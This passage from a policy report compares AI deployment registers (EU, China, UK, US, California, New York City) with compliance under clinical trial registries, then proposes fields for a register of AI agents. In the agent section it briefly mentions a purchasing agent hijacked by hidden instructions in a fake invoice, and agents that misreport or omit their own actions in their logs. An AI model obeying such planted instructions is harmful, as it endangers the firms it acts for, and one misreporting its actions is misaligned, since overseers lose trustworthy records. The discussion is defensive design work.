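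The cuts save very little work, because the provider still has to write the full assessment that the deleted field summarised, but they make the register much less useful to outside readers. Suppose a company registers a recruitment tool as exempt. The entry would show the tool's name, its purpose, and which of the four conditions the company relies on, for example "narrow procedural task". A trade union or journalist could not see the reasoning behind that claim or tell whether the tool is available in their own country. Only a regulator can demand the assessment, and it would need some reason to pick that entry.

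### When the duties start

The Omnibus postpones the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

The published text postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which define high-risk systems and set the duties of providers and deployers, but Article 49 is in Section 5. Henning (2026) pointed out in the Euractiv report *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026. The Commission did not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027, so companies would have had nowhere to register.

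The more sensible reading is probably that the registration duty doesn't apply to any systems yet. Article 49 covers systems that are high-risk under Article 6 or that a provider has exempted under that article, and Article 6 is in one of the postponed sections. Lawmakers could have avoided the doubt by postponing Article 49 as well. Article 49 also still refers to one of the fields they deleted.

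A high-risk system already on the market or in service when the EU's rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, but those for private customers have no deadline. A city could therefore keep a benefits system out of the EU database until almost ten years after Amsterdam opened its own register, and a CV-sorting tool for private employers could stay out permanently if its design never changes significantly. Suppliers update software often, so a lot will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "significant changes".

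### China's two levels

China has run a compulsory scheme for generative AI since August 2023, under measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces with other ministries. It applies to services for the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which the regulator interprets to include most chatbots. It has two levels:

- **Filing.** A company that offers a service based on its own model must pass a safety assessment and file with the national regulator. Official testing requirements from 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and an acceptable answer in at least 90% of sampled cases.
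- **Registration.** A company whose application calls a model that somebody else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure with the regulator's local office. It must then show users the name of the model and its filing number.

The second level is close to a deployment register, since several companies can build on one filed model and each must register its own application. It also records which model each application uses. A recall of a faulty model would need this information, which the EU's deployer form leaves to the provider's entry.

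| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Registrations per filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 0.35 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 0.58 |

These totals come from the regulator. Registered applications are growing faster than filed services, but at the end of 2025 there were still fewer of them. A successful model normally has many applications, so the list probably omits most of what companies build on Chinese models. This is partly because the rules exempt companies that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public. The manufacturer's purchasing agent and the city's benefits ranking would therefore be missing in China too. The regulator doesn't publish how many applications should have registered, so the number that failed to do so is unknown.

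Providers have a strong incentive to file because they may not lawfully launch without doing so. Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect, telling developers that their apps needed a permit. The safety assessment also partly tests political content. For both reasons, high compliance in China would be weak evidence of how companies elsewhere would respond to a register that could not block a launch.

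### Britain's transparency records

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools, including who is responsible, what data a tool uses, how staff use its output and what the risks are. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. Publishing these records was voluntary at first. In February 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory for central government departments, as a matter of policy rather than law.

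The Guardian reported that, by late November 2024, no Whitehall department had published a record since that announcement. A batch followed in December. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, nearly a year after the policy began. Some came from police forces and other bodies outside the departments that had to file.

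Nobody had published how many AI uses the standard covered, so the committee could not calculate what share had been registered. The closest substitute is a 2023 National Audit Office survey of government bodies, in which 32 of the 87 respondents (37%) had already deployed AI. Most had one or two uses, and many more were planning others. Not every use falls within the standard, since an internal tool for summarising documents may affect nobody outside the office. Still, 33 records from the entire public sector looks low when at least 32 central bodies were using AI more than a year earlier.

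One of the missing systems was a machine learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag claims for advance benefit payments that might be fraudulent. An internal analysis from February 2024 found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department argued that publishing more detail would help fraudsters, and that a human always made the final decision.

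### American federal inventories

In December 2020 a presidential order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year and publish the lists, and Congress made this a law two years later. The defence and intelligence agencies are exempt, as is much research. Each entry is a "use case", which here means roughly one deployment, not a broad domain.

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2022), a Stanford study, found that roughly half or more of the agencies it examined had not filed an inventory. The study relied on what agencies had made public, so an agency with no AI could look the same as one that had ignored the order.

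The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, then checked the lists. Its report *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave full information on every use. The other 15 left gaps or made mistakes, such as listing systems that turned out not to be AI.

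The auditors found a quarter of inventories complete, but one blank field in a list of several hundred uses was enough to make an inventory incomplete, so the share of fields filled in was probably far higher. The figure also doesn't show how many systems agencies left out, because the auditors mostly examined existing entries and did not search each department for missing ones.

In a separate review, the same auditors found an error that is harder to excuse at the Department of Homeland Security, which has whole offices devoted to cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity, and one of them was not AI. Officials had labelled it as AI without checking.

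The inventories have grown considerably. In December 2024, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. That label brought extra duties, such as testing and monitoring, so officials had a reason to avoid it. The Netherlands Court of Audit worried about the same incentive among Dutch organisations that assess the risk of their own systems.

### California's empty list

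A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to make an inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, buy or develop. The law defines these as systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies, and none reported a high-risk system.

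CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reported the result in 2025 and named two systems that seemed to fit the definition. The prison department uses software that scores how likely people are to reoffend. During the pandemic, the unemployment agency used a commercial fraud-scoring tool to screen claims and stopped payments on about 1.1 million, some 600,000 of which later proved legitimate.

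The unemployment case dates from 2020, so the agency may have changed its methods before the survey. The reoffending scores are harder to explain, since the statute includes criminal justice. Perhaps officials reasoned that a score that staff then consider does not "assist" a decision in the legal sense, but the ordinary meaning of the word suggests that it does. The technology department told CalMatters that it relied on agencies to report accurately and could not tell from a contract whether or how an agency was using a product.

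If the reoffending scores belonged in the inventory, California had listed none of the systems it should have, however many there were. A few entries would at least have shown that somebody had applied the definition, but readers can't tell from an empty inventory whether there was nothing to report or nobody had looked.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is unusual because it requires private deployers to disclose information. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool before using it.

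The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these disclosures. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The search took so many people because the city has no central list and each employer posts its audit on its own site.

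The 4.6% is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers.

| Employers among the 391 with a covered tool | Share that posted an audit |
|---|---|
| All 391 | 5% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 40 | 45% |
| Only the 18 | 100% |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it, and outsiders cannot tell which. Employers can easily fall outside the law because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that the law does not apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

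*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), by New York State's comptroller, came closer to measuring the rate of non-compliance. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 employers and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases, so the count depended heavily on who did the review. No court has confirmed these cases, and 32 employers are too few to represent the city.

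The agency mostly waited for complaints and had received only two in its first two years of enforcement. This is unsurprising, because a rejected candidate who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that a tool was involved. Staff at the city's helpline also sent three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

### Why the entries are missing

The American and British figures measure different things, and none is a coverage rate.

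| Duty | What was counted | Result | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | Published records, January 2025 | 33 | How many tools the standard covered |
| US federal inventories | 20 agency inventories, 2023 | 5 complete | How many uses agencies left out |
| California inventory | Nearly 200 state bodies | No high-risk systems | How many systems fit the definition |
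| New York City hiring law | 391 employers, 2024 | 18 posted audits | How many used a covered tool |
| New York City, comptroller's check | 32 employers, 2025 | At least 17 possible breaches | How many breaches a court would confirm |

An organisation may know that it should disclose a system and decide not to. The nearest example is the British benefits department's argument about fraudsters, although that concerned the system's details as well as its existence. New York employers have a more ordinary reason not to publish, since a ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected candidate sue, while the city's fines start at $500 for a first violation. An employer's lawyer might well advise against publishing, and a higher fine would change that advice only if somebody were checking.

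Narrow definitions probably account for more of the gap, because they let an organisation disclose nothing without breaking any rule. A New York employer can avoid the duty by letting a human make the final decision, even if that person almost always follows the score. A broad definition does not solve the problem if agencies interpret it themselves and nobody reviews their answers, as California shows. The American "rights or safety" label has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since officials can file an entry without the label.

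The most common reason deployments go unregistered, and perhaps the least recognized, is that officials don't know about them. Officials buy software for one purpose, and the supplier later adds an AI feature in an update. A department's central office may know about its contracts but not what staff do with them, as California's technology department said of itself. Homeland Security's mislabelled system suggests a similar gap within one agency.

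The three causes call for different treatment. Fines may overcome refusal, but an agency that has lost track of its systems needs staff and time to find them, and the threat of a fine could push it to report none. Where the problem is a bad definition, decisions that a system is not covered need to be recorded so that somebody can check them. Under the EU's rule for exempted systems, a provider that decides its hiring tool is exempt will have to put its name to that decision in a public database, whereas a New York employer that decides its tool is outside the law leaves no record.

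## How well have clinical trial registries been complied with?

Investigators who searched employers' websites in New York could not tell employers that hid their hiring tools from those that had none. Medical researchers used to have the same difficulty telling unpublished trials from trials that were never run. Since 2005 they have relied on public registries to fix this, and they have measured compliance far more carefully than anyone has for AI.

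A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, usually by comparing people who receive it with people who don't. A trial registry is a public list on which the trial's sponsor, typically a company or a university, describes the trial before anyone knows the result. Suppose a company runs eight trials of a drug that does nothing. By luck, two of them seem to show a benefit, and the company publishes only those. A doctor who searches the journals finds only the two successful trials. If the company had registered all eight at the start, the doctor could see them all and ask what happened to the other six.

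Companies have kept bad results from doctors. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cites a lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled for $2.5 million in 2004 over the suppression of trial results showing that the antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

Registering a trial also commits the sponsor to a primary outcome, the one measure the sponsor will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Without that commitment, a sponsor could measure twenty things and present whichever one improved as what the trial was designed to test.

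### The journals' rule

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000. Sim and Detmer note that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the sponsor had registered it, and set a deadline of 13 September 2005. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose by 73% over those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. According to Ganguli's *A Question of Quality*, the increase was sharpest at universities, whose researchers build careers on publications.

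The editors had no inspectors and could not fine anyone. Their rule worked partly because it applied at the start of a trial, when a sponsor doesn't know whether the result will be good. If it is, the sponsor will want to publish it in a leading journal. Registering takes little effort, and failing to register could keep the sponsor from publishing there. Once a disappointing result is in, though, the sponsor may no longer care about publishing, so the rule gave sponsors very little reason to complete their entries.

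Registry coverage rose sharply in 2005, but many early entries were incomplete. Zarin and colleagues found that companies left the primary outcome field blank in 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered between May and October of that year.

The editors did not always follow their own rule either. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked up 323 trials that leading journals had published in 2008. They found no registration for 89 of them (28%). Only 147 (46%) had been registered before the trial ended with a clear primary outcome. This is one of the few direct measurements of coverage, and it was possible because the sample came from journals rather than from a registry.

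### What American law requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to register them and to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the "primary completion date", when the last participant has a final check on the primary outcome. The law covers trials that have a link to the United States and test FDA-regulated products, except for the earliest safety and feasibility studies. The FDA can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

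For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A 2012 study put the reporting rate at 22%, and a 2015 study found that sponsors had reported 13.4% of trials on time, but both included trials to which the law did not apply. A rule in force since January 2017 settled most of the disagreement by defining covered trials through fields that sponsors fill in on the registry, so anyone can now download the registry and work out which results are overdue. Sponsors are legally responsible for keeping their entries accurate, so a sponsor whose wrong date makes a trial look overdue is still breaking the law.

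*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) measured compliance in September 2019, twenty months after the first results under the rule fell due. Of the 316,342 trials in the registry, it excluded 294,817 that the rule did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due and 666 with an official delay, which left 4,209. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and late for another 964. The remaining 1,523 had no results. US government bodies reported on time for 31.4% of their trials, a lower rate than companies or universities.

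A follow-up, DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, used the registry as it stood in January 2021 to check compliance with the law's other requirements.

| Duty | Trials it applied to | Trials that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant | 27,645 | 24,429 | 88.4% |
| Confirm the entry's accuracy every year | 16,709 | 12,632 | 75.6% |
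| Ask for any delay before the results are due | 1,354 | 893 | 66.0% |
| Supply the protocol and statistical plan with the results | 5,449 | 5,401 | 99.1% |
| Submit results within a year | 8,863 | 3,499 | 39.5% |

The 99.1% covers only trials whose results were already on the registry. Of all 8,863 trials with results due, sponsors had supplied the documents for about 61%. The 88.4% measures how many registered trials were registered on time. DeVito and Goldacre could count only trials in the registry, so the figure leaves out trials that nobody registered. Sponsors registered the other 3,216 trials late, half of them by more than 111 days.

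Experience made a large difference to compliance. Sponsors with no more than 11 registered trials submitted 19.4% of their results on time, compared with 66.5% for those with 988 or more. The least experienced sponsors were nearly as prompt as the most experienced in opening an entry (86.1% against 93.1%), but much worse at confirming it every year (61.6% against 91.7%).

### On time and missing

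On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not passed the registry's quality control. The FDA announced this on 13 April, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). In its announcement, the FDA reported that 29.6% of studies "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results submitted.

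DeVito and colleagues' 40.9% is the share of trials that reported on time, while the FDA's 29.6% is the share that had not reported at all. Of every 100 trials due in 2019, about 41 had reported on time, 23 had reported late and 36 had not reported, so the FDA's figure should be compared with 36.2%. Subtracting 29.6% from 100% and comparing the result with 40.9% would wrongly suggest that compliance had risen from 41% to 70% since 2019, because the 70% includes late results.

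| Count | Results on time | Results at any time | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 (4,209 due) | 40.9% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| DeVito and Goldacre, January 2021 (8,863 due) | 39.5% | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FDA, 2026 (number due not published) | Not published | 70.4% | 29.6% |

The share of trials without results fell by five percentage points between 2019 and 2021, while punctuality got slightly worse. Both can happen at once because a late result reduces the share without results but still counts as late. The FDA's figure is therefore not evidence that sponsors have become better at meeting the deadline.

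It is also uncertain whether the missing share has fallen since 2021, because the FDA may have selected its trials differently. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency disclosed neither the period it examined nor the mix of drug and device trials. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* reports that an independent tracker, using the same public registry, puts the missing share at only 21.5%. The campaign group attributes part of the gap to how the law was drafted, since the FDA has to look through each trial's files to be sure whether the law applies.

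Research from 2025 also suggests slow improvement. Tidmarsh, who later headed the FDA's drug centre, co-wrote a study that found better reporting after the 2017 rule than before it, especially for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Many trials remained in breach. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh also describes a second study, in which large companies generally reported better than university hospitals, and suggests that this is because large companies have departments dedicated to reporting.

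Results missing from a registry may still be available elsewhere, though doctors have to search for them. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. It found that 46% had results in a registry, but 81% had released results somewhere within five years, mostly as journal articles.

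Many missing results break no law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results on the American registry in October 2020, and the American law clearly covered only four of them. The figure of four is probably too low, because a US court had ruled that February that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017. A 2025 working group report for the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research found no ethical, scientific or public health reason to exempt trials of treatments other than drugs, and proposed requiring all trials to report results.

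### Europe's two registries

The European Union created a database of drug trials in 2004, but the public could not see it until 2011 (DeVito et al., 2022, *Trends and variation in data*). Sponsors later had to post results there within a year of finishing a trial. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due. This figure includes results posted at any time, so the comparable American figure is 63.8%.

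The European Medicines Agency then began emailing investigators whose results were overdue. Reporting reached 83.6% within a few years, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*, although European regulators could not fine sponsors at the time.

This is the best evidence that reminders work, but it has no comparison group. Goldacre and colleagues had also built a public website that ranked sponsors by compliance, which appeared in the same year as the emails, so some universities may have responded to the embarrassment rather than the reminder. The passage of time would also have raised compliance, since sponsors had longer to file late.

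A new EU law replaced these arrangements in 2022, with a new registry and national powers to punish sponsors. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner, 2026), by the founder of TranspariMED, describes a study of the first 234 trials to reach their deadline. Sponsors had reported 116 on time (49.6%) and 20 late. For the other 98 (42%), they had made no substantive results public. However, STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* reports that the same 234 trials had more than 99% of the expected registration data, which sponsors enter at the start.

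Bruckner and colleagues examined the documents that sponsors had uploaded as results, which regulators do not seem to have checked. They found 47 that omitted at least one primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some cases they could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients.

By November 2026, compliance seemed far better. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the EMA had started to publish the share of due trials without results, which it put below 10%. Reminders that the EMA had added over the summer may explain some of the improvement. But the EMA's count may include uploads that Bruckner's team would reject. If each of the 47 poor documents belonged to a different one of the 98 trials, counting every upload would have put the missing share at 51 of 234, or 22%, instead of 42%.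 Bruckner also notes that an independent dashboard shows a different compliance rate from the EMA's, perhaps because outsiders cannot see which sponsors have received extensions.

In the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), a reply to health groups, the chair of the agency's board explained that the member states, the Commission and the agency share responsibility for monitoring results. The agency runs the database, but only national regulators can enforce the law. One regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not identify overdue results, a problem the EMA has since fixed.

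### Reminders, notices and fines

The FDA has had the power to fine sponsors for years. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, and found no record of enforcement under the 2017 rule. In 2018 the agency told them that it aimed for voluntary compliance without legal action.

The FDA begins formal action with a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can send a public notice of noncompliance, and it can impose a fine if the sponsor has still not acted after 30 days. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight public notices since 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) reports two more public notices, sent in October 2026 to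 the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex. Sponsors had missed the results deadline for 5,364 trials by January 2021, so the FDA has sent fewer than one public notice for every 500 of those breaches.

The FDA has never imposed a fine. Its public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov – Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed no penalty against any of the eight names in July 2026. Sponsors who received no notice learned that the threat of a fine was remote, but the notices seem to work on those who receive them. For each of the six notices dated between 2021 and 2024, the list shows a response letter dated three and a half to ten months later. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, judged that notices usually brought compliance. Six cases are too few to show how a thousand sponsors would react, but they suggest that the FDA would not need to impose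 fines often.

UAEM petitioned the FDA to post its pre-notices on a public dashboard as well, which would have exposed many more sponsors at almost no cost. The FDA (2024) replied that it took its enforcement role seriously, but its public list still contains only the formal notices.

Observers disagree about why sponsors fail to report, and the right penalty depends on the reason. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it sent the letters in March 2026, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA regulation, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who was responsible, or sponsors that no longer exist. DeVito and colleagues' data partly support both explanations. Companies met the deadline more often than universities did, which suggests that organisation matters. But once a trial was overdue,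 a company's results were more likely to stay missing than a university's, which would be expected if some companies were withholding results on purpose.

Campaigners have tried to fill the gap left by regulators. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for public audits and for holding individuals to account. DeVito, Goldacre and colleagues later built a tracker that lists every overdue trial under the American law and names its sponsor. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, according to the tracker's website, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* UAEM used the tracker's data to contact 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), though some institutions improved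 markedly and others declined. Without a comparison group, a change that small could easily have happened anyway, and three months is a short time to prepare a trial's results.

The FDA's mass email in March 2026 was a better test of what a regulator can achieve cheaply. The agency searched the registry for trials whose results seemed overdue and sent automated messages instead of reviewing each case. TranspariMED, which had recommended this approach, expected hundreds of missing results to appear. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the New York Times that the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and start issuing fines. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and check how many complied.

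Sponsors comply better when the regulator itself requires the study. The FDA can require a company to carry out follow-up studies after it approves a drug, so it knows which company must do which study. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published most of the results, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. However, Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) found many follow-up studies behind schedule or overdue.

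### Did registration change medicine?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) offers striking evidence that registration changed the results trials reported. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards, when registration had become normal for such trials.

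Drugs are unlikely to have become that much worse. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that sponsors could previously choose their main result after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If investigators had been free to make that measure their main result, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

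Other changes around 2000 could also have contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%. Journals adopted stricter standards for reporting trials from the mid-1990s, and care for heart patients improved, so a new drug had to beat better treatment than its predecessors had faced. Because almost all the registered trials are recent and almost all the unregistered ones are old, the 55 trials cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether industry co-funding or the use of placebos could explain the fall, and neither did. The fall is also large enough that registration probably contributed, even if other reforms account for much of it.

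Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes between registration and publication. Among the 147 properly registered trials in Mathieu and colleagues' sample, 46 (31%) had a different primary outcome in the journal from the one in the registry. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 of those 23 it helped produce a statistically significant result.

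In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct trial reports that departed from the planned outcomes. They compared 67 new trials in five leading medical journals with what the investigators had planned to measure, and wrote to the editors about the 58 that had misreported their outcomes. The journals published 23 of the letters. A registry therefore makes outcome switching visible to anyone who compares a trial's entry with its published report, but few editors had been doing so, and some did not welcome the comparison from outsiders.

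### Who else knows about an AI deployment?

Before a trial begins, an ethics committee has to approve it, volunteers sign consent forms, and a funder may agree to pay for it. If the trial succeeds, a journal receives the article. These parties outside the sponsor keep records that do not depend on the registry, so an auditor can check the registry against them, as Mathieu and colleagues did with published articles. In Europe, a sponsor applies for permission to run a drug trial through the same system that feeds the public registry. This probably explains why registration data for the 234 trials were almost complete but the results, which sponsors owe after they get permission, were not.

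Most AI deployments, unlike clinical trials, have no outside party who must know about them. A manufacturer needs no outside approval to switch on a purchasing agent that can spend €5,000 an order. Its software supplier knows that the firm is a customer, but may not know what it uses the software for. A benefit applicant ranked lower by an AI system signs nothing and may never learn that the system exists. For deployments that do need outside approval, such as a chatbot app that Apple will not offer in China without a permit, compliance with trial registries is a fair guide to how many organisations would file. For the rest, a better guide is probably compliance with New York's hiring law, which produced audits from 18 of 391 employers.

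The journals' rule is hard to copy for a related reason. Researchers want publication, which a journal can refuse, and they want it most before they know the result. A private company that uses AI to sort CVs needs nothing from anyone who cares about a register, unless it sells to government or its insurer starts to ask about registration.

Trials are also designed to produce a result, which is due on a date anyone can calculate. A deployment can run for years without anyone measuring whether it works, as the Dutch auditors found for 42 of 120 government systems. Deployments have no natural end, so a register of them would have to rely on regular updates. The closest equivalent in medicine is the yearly confirmation, which sponsors had made on time for 75.6% of trials, but for only 61.6% of those run by the smallest sponsors. Most organisations that use AI would resemble those small sponsors,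 with few entries and nobody employed to maintain them. They would also not be subject to the journals' rule, which gives even the smallest trial sponsor a reason to register.

Some features of trial registries would work well in a deployment register. It could define duties in terms of its own data fields, as the 2017 rule did, so that outsiders could calculate which updates were overdue without asking the regulator. It could make organisations liable for errors in their entries. It could also send automatic reminders, which cost very little and may have done much to raise European reporting from half to five sixths. But the EMA could send reminders only because the trials were already in its database, and a deployment register could not remind an employer that had never registered its CV-sorting tool.

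## What would a register of AI agents need to record?

A clinical trial's registry entry describes a plan that the sponsor should not change once the trial has begun. An AI agent is harder to describe because it can change while in use. In a single month, the company that supplies the manufacturer's purchasing agent may replace the model inside it, an IT administrator may connect it to another database, and a manager may raise its spending limit. Each change could make part of the agent's registry entry out of date.

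The register's fields should answer the questions people would bring to it. A small supplier that receives an order at 3 a.m. for forty times the usual quantity would want to know whose agent sent it, whether the agent was authorized to order that much, and whom to call. If researchers find a flaw in a model, a regulator would want a list of the agents that run on it and could do damage. After a loss, an auditor would want to know what the agent did and whether anyone could have stopped it sooner.

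### Eight questions

| Question | What to record | Who knows | How often it changes | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The deployer's legal name and a contact point with staff | Deployer | Rarely | Yes |
| On whose behalf does it act? | The firm, its customers or one user; anyone else who pays for its choices | Deployer, provider | Rarely for a firm's own agent, every session for a consumer's | Yes, without individuals' names |
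| What may it do? | Purpose, conditions, permitted actions, limits | Deployer | Whenever a manager changes a rule | Purpose and kinds of action, but not exact limits |
| What can it reach? | Every account, file and system that its login opens | Deployer's IT staff | Whenever somebody connects a tool | Broad categories |
| Which model and tools does it run on? | Model and version, platform, outside tools | Provider | With each update, perhaps monthly | Model family |
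| How far does it act without approval? | Steps that need a human, and how many requests that person handles | Deployer | Occasionally | Yes |
| How can it be stopped? | Who can stop it, how, and how long it takes | Deployer, provider | Rarely | Emergency contact only |
| Where are its logs? | Who keeps them, for how long, and who can alter them | Provider, deployer | Rarely | No |

The stated purpose should include the conditions under which the agent may act, not just a label such as "client communications", because Voroshilov's email agent broke the rules far more often when its instructions left out the conditions for sending. For the purchasing agent, the conditions might be that the supplier is on the approved list and stock has fallen below a set level.

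*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project of the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) on how public services should deal with agents, separates permissions into access to information, actions, and approval or signature. RIA warns that permission to retrieve information should not automatically include permission to act on it, and that permission to do a task does not settle who must sign. A registration form could use the same three headings. They would help distinguish an agent that reads every invoice but pays none, which is a privacy risk, from one that pays invoices it can't check, which is mainly a financial risk.

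The most useful thing a register of agents could record is probably the gap between what an agent is allowed to do and what its access lets it do. A firm might allow its agent only to place orders, while the agent's login also lets it change a supplier's bank details. Nobody would notice this in normal use, but a fraudster who sent the agent a fake invoice with hidden instructions would be limited only by what the login allows. The manager who wrote the agent's rules is unlikely to know what the login allows, so someone from IT has to fill in the field on access.

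"A human approves larger orders" sounds equally safe whether a manager considers five requests a day or clicks through 300 in 50 minutes, at ten seconds each. Recording the number of requests per approver takes almost no effort and lets a reader tell these cases apart.

An agent's logs may be unreliable, because a faulty agent may omit or misreport its own actions and the company that runs it has a reason to alter the logs after an accident. Records that other parties keep are stronger evidence. When an agent places an order, the supplier has a copy of the order and the bank has a copy of the payment, and either could digitally sign its copy so that any later change could be detected. A register entry should therefore name the outside parties that keep their own records.

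Some details would be harmful to publish. If everyone could see that an agent pays any invoice up to €5,000, fraudsters would send invoices for €4,900. Attackers could use the exact versions of an agent's tools to work out which known flaws to try. A regulator needs the payment limits and the tool versions, so the register would need a public part and a confidential part. Neither part should name individual customers. A travel company's booking agent may act for 10,000 people in a week, and the airline only has to know about the customer whose ticket it is selling.

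### An entry for the purchasing agent

With invented details, the manufacturer's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The manufacturer; purchasing duty desk, with a telephone that staff answer day and night | Everyone |
| Acts for | The manufacturer only; the agent's provider earns no commission from suppliers | Everyone |
| Purpose | Reordering parts and consumables for two factories | Everyone |
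| Affects | About 140 suppliers, 60 of them with fewer than ten staff | Everyone |
| Conditions | Supplier on the approved list; stock below the reorder level | Regulator |
| May read | Stock levels, price lists, past orders, suppliers' emails | Everyone |
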